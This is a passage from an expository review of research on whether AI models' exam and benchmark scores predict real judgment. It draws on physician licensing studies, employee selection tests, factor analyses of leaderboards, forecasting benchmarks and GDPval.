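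A later study of 539 family physicians, *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024), found that each point lost on the Canadian written exam was associated with 0.6% higher odds of a complaint that the regulator did not dismiss. The study adds only a little support, because just 38 of the physicians had such a complaint and it used a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

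### Tests for other jobs

Employers have the same problem as licensing bodies, and psychologists have studied the tests employers use for decades. A job knowledge test asks about facts and procedures the job requires. A general mental ability test measures reasoning with words, numbers or shapes. In a situational judgment test, the candidate reads about a problem at work and chooses among possible responses. For instance, a shop manager might learn that two employees want the same week off, when only one can be away. Some situational judgment tests ask for the best response, and others ask what the candidate would do.

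For years, the standard summary ranked general mental ability among the best predictors of job performance, with a correlation of 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier researchers had often corrected too much for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that comes from studying only the people an employer has hired. The earlier researchers had estimated the narrowing from studies that tested applicants before hiring, then applied the same large correction to studies of current employees, whom employers had mostly chosen for reasons other than their test scores. About 80% of the studies were of current employees.

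| Type of test | Older estimate (1998) | Revised estimate (2022) | Nine settings in ten should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgment, best response | – | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgment, likely response | – | 0.26 | 0.11 |

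These figures come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which also gives a newer estimate of 0.23 for general mental ability. Some psychologists dispute the revision and think it involves too many subjective choices about when to correct.

Job knowledge tests predict job performance better than situational judgment tests do, accounting for about 16% of the variation against 7%. Someone who thinks knowledge and judgment are separate abilities might expect the opposite. But the figures come from different studies of different jobs, and the ranges overlap. A multiple-choice question about holiday weeks may also be a poor measure of judgment. In a 2007 meta-analysis of situational judgment tests by McDaniel and colleagues, 95% of the studies tested people who already had the job, so there is little evidence on how these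 tests work for applicants.

Sackett and colleagues conclude more generally that tests designed around a particular job tend to predict better than tests of broad traits. They also point out that job knowledge tests make little sense for people who will learn the job after being hired. Candidates with high scores have usually done similar work or trained for it.

### Why the prediction may not carry over

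The argument for applying these results to models is that physicians with higher exam scores have patients who do slightly better, and leading models have very high exam scores, so those models should give good medical advice.

But every physician in the outcome studies had also finished medical school and treated patients under supervision. They had sent people home, seen some come back worse and had a senior colleague tell them what they had missed. The exam did not measure this experience directly, and didn't have to, because nobody practises without that training. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty* describes how a good result on Spain's medical exam leads to four or five years of residency. So for a person, a good score is grounds for starting supervised practice.

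Unlike a physician, a model can get a high score without having treated patients, because it can learn from text. That text may include thousands of case reports, and developers also train models with feedback on their answers, so a model may well learn something about judgment. The exam score alone cannot show that it has. The physician studies don't settle this either, because they included no one who knew all the facts but had never treated a patient.

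A high score may also be a sign of habits such as preparing thoroughly and checking one's work. If those habits help keep patients alive, extra knowledge is not the whole reason that physicians' scores predict good care. A high score doesn't imply that a model has the same habits.

Wen and colleagues tested some of these assumptions on eight models, including OpenAI's o1, by altering medical questions that the models had answered correctly. When the answer options were shuffled, the larger models mostly kept their answers, but the small ones often changed theirs, which suggests that the small models had memorised answers but could not reliably apply the knowledge. When none of the options was correct, all the models often picked one anyway. Most stayed consistent less than 40% of the time when only the instructions mentioned that the answer could be "none of the above". The models date from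 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers expected people to cope well with these changes but did not test any people.

### Four Spanish exams

Spain ranks candidates for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy with four multiple-choice exams of the same design. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' results on the January 2026 exams with those of the human candidates. The exams had 839 valid questions. The study tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and with one that asked it to act as an expert. Each of these 12 configurations was run once on the exams.

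The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly, and 99.5% of those on the medical exam, where the average candidate got 65.3%. The eight strongest configurations all scored between 93.4% and 94.8%, which is too close to rank them with confidence. Of the 828 questions with complete data, all twelve configurations answered the same 668 correctly.

The researchers then tested whether the same questions are hard for models and people. For each question, they calculated the share of candidates who got it right and the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45). This correlation compares questions rather than models, so it doesn't directly show whether the exam ranks models correctly.

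The correlation is low partly because the models got most questions right, which leaves little difference in difficulty to compare. To measure this effect, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that find the same questions hard as people do but are better at all of them by the same amount. The simulated correlation was about 0.63, even with most scores at the maximum. In the simulation, every configuration correctly answered about 51 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, compared with 147 in the actual results.

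There were no questions that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong. This is evidence against the common worry that a model may do well on hard questions but fail basic ones, at least on exams of this kind. However, the simulation also produced no such questions, so their absence doesn't show that models and people differ.

The mismatch may arise because people find questions about rare diseases or obscure drugs hard, while a model that has learned from a vast amount of text has less trouble with them. The models may also have memorised similar questions. The exams were recent, but the researchers did not test whether the training data contained such questions. They did check whether the wording gave the answers away. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but they found no clear evidence that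 the models relied on such clues.

They also used a Claude model to classify the explanations for 238 of GPT-5.2's correct answers. It labelled 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning, but reasoning was more common on the medical exam, at 62%. No clinician checked these labels, and a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

A hard exam question is useful because it separates human candidates who know more from those who know less, but it may not separate models this way. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore caution against treating a model's high score as evidence of professional competence equivalent to a person's high score. They had no data on clinical work by either models or people, and they add that their results neither establish how models would perform in clinical work nor invalidate the exams for people.

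### Checking scores on models

A model's exam score could still predict good decisions even if the model did not learn the way a physician does. Researchers can check whether it does, as they did with physicians.

Whether exam scores predict performance is in some ways easier to test with models than with physicians. Researchers cannot learn how a physician who failed the licensing exam would have treated patients, but they can give cases to a model with any score. They can also give every model the same cases, whereas physicians treat different patients in different hospitals. Wen and colleagues found some support for scores being predictive, as models with higher original scores tended to be more consistent when the questions changed. They still consider multiple-choice tests a good way to roughly gauge a model's clinical abilities before testing it on a particular task.

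Such a check would need repeating, though, because developers often replace a model within months, whereas Tamblyn and colleagues could follow their physicians for up to twelve years. If the next model has had more training on exam questions, its score may rise without its decisions improving, and predictions based on the correlation in older models would then overestimate how well it makes decisions.

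## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the tasks are as different as graduate science and handling bank customers' requests. If a general ability causes this pattern, it could also explain much of the correlation between recall and judgment scores. Researchers look for such an ability with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

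### From a table of scores to a general factor

Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so the researcher converts every score to standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average, and then correlates each column with every other. The simplest factor model assumes that each score has two parts:

$$z_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j$$

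Here *z* is a model's converted score on benchmark *j*, and *g* is the model's position on a general factor and is the same for every benchmark. The *loading*, λ, is how strongly the score depends on that factor. The remainder, *e*, is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including noise. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

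Nobody can observe *g*, but the loadings can be estimated from the correlations. Suppose a science test correlates at 0.72 with a coding test and at 0.63 with a law test, and the coding and law tests correlate at 0.56. The science test's loading is then the square root of 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for law. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that comes from the factor, which is 81% for science, 64% for coding and 49% for law. A model's position on the factor is roughly a weighted average of its scores.

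Three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations, so a single factor would fit this example with almost any numbers. Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations and only twelve loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit them. For example, if two coding tests are more strongly correlated than their loadings imply, the researcher may need a second factor for coding. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They repeat the calculation on tables of random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random tables.

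### One main factor on a large leaderboard

Zhu applied these methods to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main results come from the 96 configurations, out of 421, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, reasoning over long documents and following instructions. The other four stand in for paid work: GDPval, a set of professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which models complete tasks by typing computer commands; and two tests from the τ-Bench family, in which models use tools to help simulated customers.

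The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and the work-like tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. The largest factor explained 9.53 benchmarks' worth of the variation across all twelve, while the largest factor in random tables rarely exceeded 1.79. The second-largest factor in the real data explained only 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to beat chance. By the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, the twelve benchmarks share a single factor.

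Zhu also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the largest one was, since a single factor would account for all the common variance by definition. Common variance is the variation that benchmarks share, and the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Those scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the result is not fully independent support.

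### Release date and model size

Release date accounts for about half the variation in models' positions on Zhu's main factor (R² = 0.505). To see what would remain without this trend, Zhu fitted a line to each benchmark showing how scores rose with release date, kept only each configuration's distance above or below the line, and reran the factor analysis.

After the date adjustment, the main factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop is −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are also consistent with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell more, by 24.1 points, but from a higher starting point of 90.2%. Parallel analysis still supported one factor after the adjustment. So the general factor is probably more than a time trend, and models from the same period also seem to differ in general strength.

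Release date is a proxy for better training methods, newer data and larger models, which raise scores. Controlling for it therefore also removes the effect of real progress. Earlier studies could examine model size more directly because developers of open models usually publish the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) narrowed 3,862 open models to 591, mainly by removing near-copies. Scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (a correlation of 0.54), with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion parameters.

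Ilić and Gignac expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, as in people, but the data did not fit that structure. Scores on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so these tests ranked the models almost identically. The general factor may be so strong partly because tests for models often have hundreds of questions, which reduces noise in the scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full intelligence test for people would.

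In an older study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and instead found three factors. With so few models, the number of factors can easily depend on which models and tasks the researchers include.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used far more data, covering 4,395 open models and 19 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and working out what shape some drawing code produces. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task showing how scores rise with model size, and correlated how far models scored above or below those curves. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement between tasks.

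In a standard factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for size and proposes a different statistical model, in which size influences several abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve. This model has two factors of similar importance, which account for 41% and 36% of the common variance.

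However, size does not seem to have split the factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its two largest factors had shares of 41% and 37%. Zhu initially attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to the correction for size, but later withdrew that reading. A similar transformation of Zhu's own data instead raised the main factor's share to 91.8%. These percentages depend heavily on the method, so none of them should be treated as a fixed property of language models.

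### A factor does not have to be an ability

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical pattern, from a general ability that causes the pattern. The pattern can exist without the ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on 80 of them at random, any two tests would share about 64 skills. If all the skills mattered equally, the tests would correlate at about 64/80, or 0.80, which is close to the average correlation on Zhu's leaderboard. A factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no general ability existed.

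Language models also differ from a random sample of people. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping internet text, and that developers tune them for well-known benchmarks and intend each generation to improve on the last. A developer who works on science questions, coding and customer service before a release will raise all three scores together, whether or not the skills depend on one another.

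A strong general factor is therefore no evidence that training a model on more exam questions would also improve its decisions. The factor is derived from correlations across models that differ in many ways, and these correlations cannot show the effect of changing only one.

### Predicting work-like scores from the other benchmarks

Zhu ran a second kind of test, which requires less from the data than finding a separate factor does. For each of the four work-like benchmarks, Zhu predicted the scores from the other eleven benchmarks and checked the predictions on configurations not used in the fitting.

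| Information used | Variation in work-like scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and details of the model | 80% |

A plain average of the benchmark scores provides most of the predictive accuracy. The three factors reduce the error a little further, and the 95% interval for that reduction excludes zero. This gain appeared with the two linear methods, which fitted best, but two methods based on decision trees did better with the plain average. The three factors also made the eight other benchmarks slightly easier to predict, so the extra information is not specific to work.

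The first of the three factors alone explained only 11%. Zhu notes that this factor's exact direction is hard to determine from these data, so the average is a safer summary of a model's general strength.

These results are encouraging for anyone choosing a model for work by its benchmark scores, but they are weaker evidence about recall. The eleven benchmarks always included the other three work-like ones, so a good prediction of GDPval may depend more on Terminal-Bench than on GPQA Diamond. Zhu did not hide all four at once. An average of eleven tests is also less noisy than any single recall test.

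### Where the knowledge tests sit

The three-factor analysis hints at which knowledge tests are closest to the work-like ones. Zhu describes the factors as practical work, academic knowledge, and physics and hard reasoning. The table shows the loadings after the date adjustment.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Work | Academic | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
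| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Tasks using computer commands | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| τ³-Banking | Banking requests | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, with a penalty for wrong answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
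| SciCode | Scientific coding | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Harder tasks using computer commands | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Each loading measures how strongly a benchmark is related to one factor among models that are equal on the other two. Because the factors are correlated, a loading can be slightly above 1, and GPQA Diamond's scores can still be related to GDPval's even though its loading on the work factor is 0.01.

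GPQA Diamond and AA-Omniscience both test knowledge, but only AA-Omniscience loads on the same factor as GDPval. One possible reason is that AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, so a model has to recognise when it doesn't know something to score well. That ability probably helps in professional work too. If so, recall benchmarks that penalise guessing might predict judgment better than those that reward it.

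There are other possible reasons. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice and the leading models are close to its maximum score, so it may no longer measure progress that still raises GDPval scores. The academic factor also includes IFBench, which tests instruction-following and has little to do with academic knowledge. The hard-reasoning factor may partly reflect difficulty, since its three highest loadings belong to CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and τ³-Banking, where Zhu found that scores cluster near the bottom of the scale.

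The evidence for these groups is weak. None of the rules Zhu tried for choosing the number of factors selected three, so under the plan fixed in advance, the work-like benchmarks do not form a separate factor. The hard-reasoning factor correlates at 0.67 with the work factor and 0.72 with the academic factor. The intervals for the loadings are also wide, from 0.44 to 0.99 for GDPval and from 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench. Zhu treats the grouping as a hypothesis to test on new data.

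### Whether a specific test adds anything

A benchmark for a particular ability should predict performance on tasks that need that ability better than a model's general strength does. In the study by Gevers and Daelemans, common-sense scores clearly improved predictions for tasks about mistaken beliefs and physical events, and helped somewhat for recognising what a sentence takes for granted. Predictions for implied meanings and indirect requests were useful under only one of the two ways of scoring answers. Predictions for reading a speaker's emotions failed under both, and predictions for sarcasm remained useless.

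Across all the pairs, benchmarks also correlated less strongly with the tasks they were supposed to match than with the others. Going by the benchmarks' labels, a test of social common sense should be best at predicting social tasks, and a test of physical common sense should be best at predicting physical ones.

Repairing a benchmark did not make it more predictive either. The study included revised versions of all four common-sense benchmarks, in which researchers had earlier removed or reworded bad questions. Gevers and Daelemans had worked on one of these revisions. Most of the revised tests ranked the 23 models much as the originals did. The exception was a reworded version of WinoGrande, which tests whether models can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Its rank correlation with the mistaken-belief task was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

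The benchmarks look even less useful for choosing a model. A model's rank on a common-sense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by an average of six places. If the rankings were unrelated, the average difference would be about 7.7 places. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common, or none.

But the tasks were short, and one had only 31 questions, so few that noise alone could hide a moderate link. Gevers and Daelemans tested open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the available options instead of having it write answers. This makes the scores comparable, but it leaves out much of what a model does when it gives advice. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of MMLU questions, also predicted performance on the mistaken-belief task, so at least part of a model's success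 on that task probably comes from general ability.

### Why APTBench found weak and negative correlations

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between scores on five general benchmarks, including MMLU, and scores on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and reacts to the results. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by up to about 30 points on one of these tasks, SWE-bench Verified, which requires models to fix real software bugs.

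This seems to conflict with the strong correlations on Zhu's leaderboard, but the comparison covered at most twelve models, and fewer on some tests because developers had not published every score. With twelve models, even an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.57. The MMLU scores were also mostly between 80 and 90, while scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from around 20 to over 60. Such a narrow range of recall scores would weaken the correlation even if recall were a good predictor across a wider group of models.

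The MMLU scores were for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, while the agent scores were for the finished versions. Two base models with similar knowledge can receive very different training afterwards, and their MMLU scores cannot reflect that difference. Qin and colleagues took the scores from developers' own reports, and they tried to match the software that ran each agent test but could not always do so.

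These results show that MMLU is little help in choosing among strong models with nearly the same score, but they do not show that knowledge and agent skills are unrelated across models in general. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score in the group but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. On a test of school mathematics, GLM-4.5 scored under 80 while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 both scored above 92, yet the three had similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

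Qin and colleagues also built their own benchmark for base models. They turned steps from records of agents and people completing real tasks into multiple-choice questions and short completions. For example, a model might read a description of the work so far and choose the best next step. The base models' scores correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that a multiple-choice test can predict practical performance if its questions are about the decisions that come up in the work. However, the comparison with MMLU is not quite fair, because several models were missing from the new test.

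### Old models, new models and models released together

A recall score can reliably distinguish old models from new ones even when it is a poor guide to choosing between two new ones. Suppose there are four generations of three models each, and every model beats all earlier generations on both recall and judgment. But within each generation, ranking the models by judgment reverses their order on recall. The rank correlation across all twelve models is 0.89. Among the three newest, the ones a buyer would normally consider, it is −1.

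Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but leaderboards do mix older and newer models. Zhu grouped 409 configurations by their scores and found two clusters. One had a median release date of September 2025 and averaged 13.7 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, while the other had a median release date of March 2026 and averaged 37.1. Almost any broad benchmark would separate most of the models in one cluster from those in the other. Someone deciding whether to replace an old model can therefore learn a good deal from a recall score, unless the newer models all score near the maximum.

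There is much less evidence about models released around the same time. Krakauer grouped models by release period and compared their scores on MMLU, two mathematics tests and a coding test. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later ones. The correlation may have fallen because developers have begun to specialise, or because scores on these older tests have become too close together to correlate well. The fall could also be chance, since four models are far too few to measure a correlation reliably.

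Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release period when choosing among current ones, since this removes most of the time trend. An average over many benchmarks should help more than a single recall score, but it may still be too rough. Across all 96 configurations, the average predicted work-like scores with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. That error is small compared with the difference between an old model and a new one, but two models released in the same month may well differ by less. Zhu did not test how well the average predicts these scores within a single release period.

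## Forecasting, business and professional decisions

Outside medicine, forecasting is the easiest kind of judgment to score, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The forecaster still has to weigh incomplete evidence and decide how sure to be. Professional work is harder to score because experts usually have to compare finished documents, and good judgment is only part of what they reward.

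### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If a model gives a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver on time and the goods arrive on time, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If they arrive late, it scores 0.7², or 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

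If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the average score over many such forecasts is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. If the supplier is on time 70% of the time, a model that forecasts 70% will average 0.21. A model that forecasts 95% will average 0.27, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Both models would have the same accuracy, because both forecasts make on-time delivery the more likely outcome.

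Some researchers add up the squared differences for every possible answer. With two answers, this doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

### Forecasting and general ability

*ForecastBench* (2024) tests forecasts about real events. In its early results, models with higher Chatbot Arena scores tended to forecast better, with a correlation of −0.68 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes on which of two replies they prefer, so it measures general quality rather than knowledge.

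Forecasts of real events can take months to check, and each event happens only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulations instead in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused a simulated world, gave 24 models a written report on it and collected their forecasts. Then they ran the world forward 1,000 times with different random events. The share of runs in which a forecast event happened gave a close estimate of its true probability, so they could compare each forecast with that estimate rather than with a single outcome that may have been due to chance.

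The results had an overall rank correlation of 0.86 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93) with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks into one scale. The correlation varied widely between tasks.

| Simulation | What the models forecast | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| City-building game | Events with a 5–95% chance | 0.80 |
| City-building game | Rare events | 0.75 |
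| City-building game | Future quantities | 0.82 |
| Strategy game | Events with a 5–95% chance | 0.18 |
| Strategy game | Rare events | 0.34 |
| Strategy game | Future quantities | 0.59 |
| Strategy game | Events, after learning one fact about the future | 0.38 |
| Epidemic | Infections without a vaccine | 0.75 |
| Epidemic | Infections with a vaccination campaign | 0.67 |

The weakest result comes from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. More capable models were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (a correlation of 0.72), but their scores were only slightly better because all 24 models set their probabilities too low on average. None of them beat a simple forecast based on how often similar events happened in other games. When given a relevant fact, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction at least 86% of the time, but often by the wrong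 amount.

In the epidemic, the standard equations for disease spread, applied to the report's figures, predicted infections without a vaccine more accurately than 17 of the 24 models did. The models' training data almost certainly covered these equations. However, Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the models may have had little chance to work through them.

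Models that do better in simulations also seem to be better at forecasting real events. Lee and colleagues report that simulation scores have a correlation of 0.90 with Metaculus FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, two leaderboards for real-event forecasting. After they controlled for general ability, both correlations stayed positive, but their intervals included zero. Using an earlier version of the benchmark that had only the strategy game, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.43 with ForecastBench across 30 models.

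*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built on Freeciv. Models forecast what will happen, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive a rival is, and predict the effects of a change such as adding money to a treasury. The combined score correlated with real forecasting leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95, but each correlation was calculated from only four to six models. With four models, even a perfect correlation would not be statistically significant on the paper's significance test.

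Li and colleagues conclude that CivWorldBench measures forecasting specifically, because it correlated less with Artificial Analysis's general index (0.76 across eleven models) than with other forecasting benchmarks. A fairer test is to compare how well CivWorldBench and the general index predict forecasting scores for the same models. The general index correlated slightly more strongly with ForecastBench and FutureEval (0.96 to 0.99) than CivWorldBench did (0.86 to 0.95). It did much worse on Prophet Arena, but only three models had all the scores. There are too few models to tell which predicts forecasting better.

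The general index had a rank correlation of 0.84 with CivWorldBench scores for forecasting visible quantities, but only 0.07 with scores for inferring rivals' hidden traits. The low correlation is weak evidence of a gap between general ability and insight into other players, because the models ranked rivals correctly only 50% to 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With scores so close to chance, no benchmark could have predicted the models' order well.

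### Knowledge and forecasting in the same models

None of these comparisons uses a test of knowledge alone. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it scores the same models on both knowledge and forecasting. The models give a probability for each possible answer in many kinds of decision, from spotting phishing messages to choosing an agent's next step. The aim was to find out which decisions a fast model can make without reasoning at length.

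Forecasting was the hardest of 13 domains for 25 of the 29 models with full results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, answering 61.6% of forecasting questions correctly, compared with 91.6% of questions about knowledge and reasoning. One forecasting task is to pick which of three energy prices will rise most over 90 days. Nobody can answer such questions reliably, so the lower scores do not by themselves show poor judgment.

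The models' rankings are more informative. Across all 29 models, rankings by published score on knowledge and reasoning and on forecasting have a correlation of 0.85, so knowledge and reasoning scores are a good guide to forecasting across the full range, from very small models to the leading ones. Among the 17 models that scored between 71% and 83% on knowledge and reasoning, the correlation is only 0.27, and zero is well within its interval. GPT-5.6 Luna came 20th on knowledge and reasoning but 8th on forecasting, while gpt-oss-120b came 6th on knowledge and reasoning and joint 14th on forecasting.

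Even the higher figure may be an overestimate. The forecasting questions are about events that have already happened, and Chen and colleagues warn that models may have seen some of the benchmark's material in training. If a model's training data included an event's outcome, the question may test recall rather than forecasting.

Longer reasoning can make a model more accurate but worse at judging how sure it should be. Chen and colleagues let four open models reason for up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430 on the scale from 0 to 2. Its average confidence in its chosen answer rose far more than its accuracy, from 81.4% to 97.4%.

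A simplified case shows how this can happen. If every question had two answers and the model was equally confident each time, those figures would give a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.44 without reasoning and 0.46 with it. With reasoning, the model makes fewer mistakes, but each one adds more to the score. These results cover all the tasks in which a model judges a fixed input, so they don't show how reasoning affects forecasting in particular. They matter to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide when a person should check its answer.

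### From a forecast to a decision

Li and colleagues tested whether good forecasting leads to better choices by having one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, play Freeciv with advice on its plans. The four advisers were three other models and a second copy of Flash-Next. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four, but its advice lowered the player's score by an average of 0.66 points compared with having the player review its own plans. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast less well and raised the score by 1.40, and Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28. The result shows that the best forecaster need not give the best advice, though four advisers are too few to establish a pattern.

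In one game, the player had treated a possible loss as certain. Claude Opus 5 corrected the mistake and recommended spending the remaining gold on one well-defended unit, which saved two cities. In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered. The precaution may still have been reasonable, since one game cannot show how likely the attack was.

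A model can also work out the right choice and then make a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models on problems that resemble a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who always picks the machine with the best average so far may never discover a better one. A standard rule avoids this by adding a bonus to each machine's average, with larger bonuses for machines the player has tried less often. The player then picks the machine with the highest total.

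The researchers told the models to calculate these totals before choosing. The written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, the models picked the machine with the best payouts so far in 58% of cases and the one that was best under the rule in only 21%. Further training, which rewarded the models for good choices, narrowed the gap. The Gemma 2 models are small and date from 2024, so current leading models may behave differently. Still, anyone who tested only whether these models could state the rule, or even do the calculation, would have greatly overestimated how well they choose.

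A model can do well on single decisions and still fail at whole tasks. In System1-Arena, three models each had 67.8% accuracy on single steps taken from records of agents at work, but they completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of whole tasks. Each single step starts from a recorded situation, whereas in a whole task a bad choice affects the steps that follow. If a single mistake ruined a twenty-step task, a model that got 95% of steps right would complete 36% of tasks, and one that got 90% right would complete 12%.

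### What GDPval measures

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known tests of professional work, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and at least three other people review it before it enters the benchmark.

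Experts in the same occupation judge the results by comparing two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since experts might recognize a model by its writing habits.

This is realistic work, but many of the decisions have already been made when the model starts. The model is told what to produce and given the context, and it cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs, people often have to find out what they should be working on. The models performed worse when they were given less context.

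*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examines a task in which the model creates a tool for assessing the risk of giving a federal grant to an applicant. Designing the tool takes some judgment about which risks matter. But the task ends when the model delivers the tool, so the model never has to decide whether to fund a doubtful applicant.

Presentation also affects the ratings. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with experts rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than a professional's. It was particularly strong on formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt telling it to check its files and layouts raised its win rate by five percentage points, but is unlikely to have made it a better judge of what a client needs. GDPval scores probably depend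 more on skilled execution than on judgment.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 workplace requests involving large spreadsheets. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in only 38.3% of attempts. Each request has about 11 requirements, so a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 39% of attempts if its mistakes were independent. The low score is therefore compatible with meeting most of the requirements.

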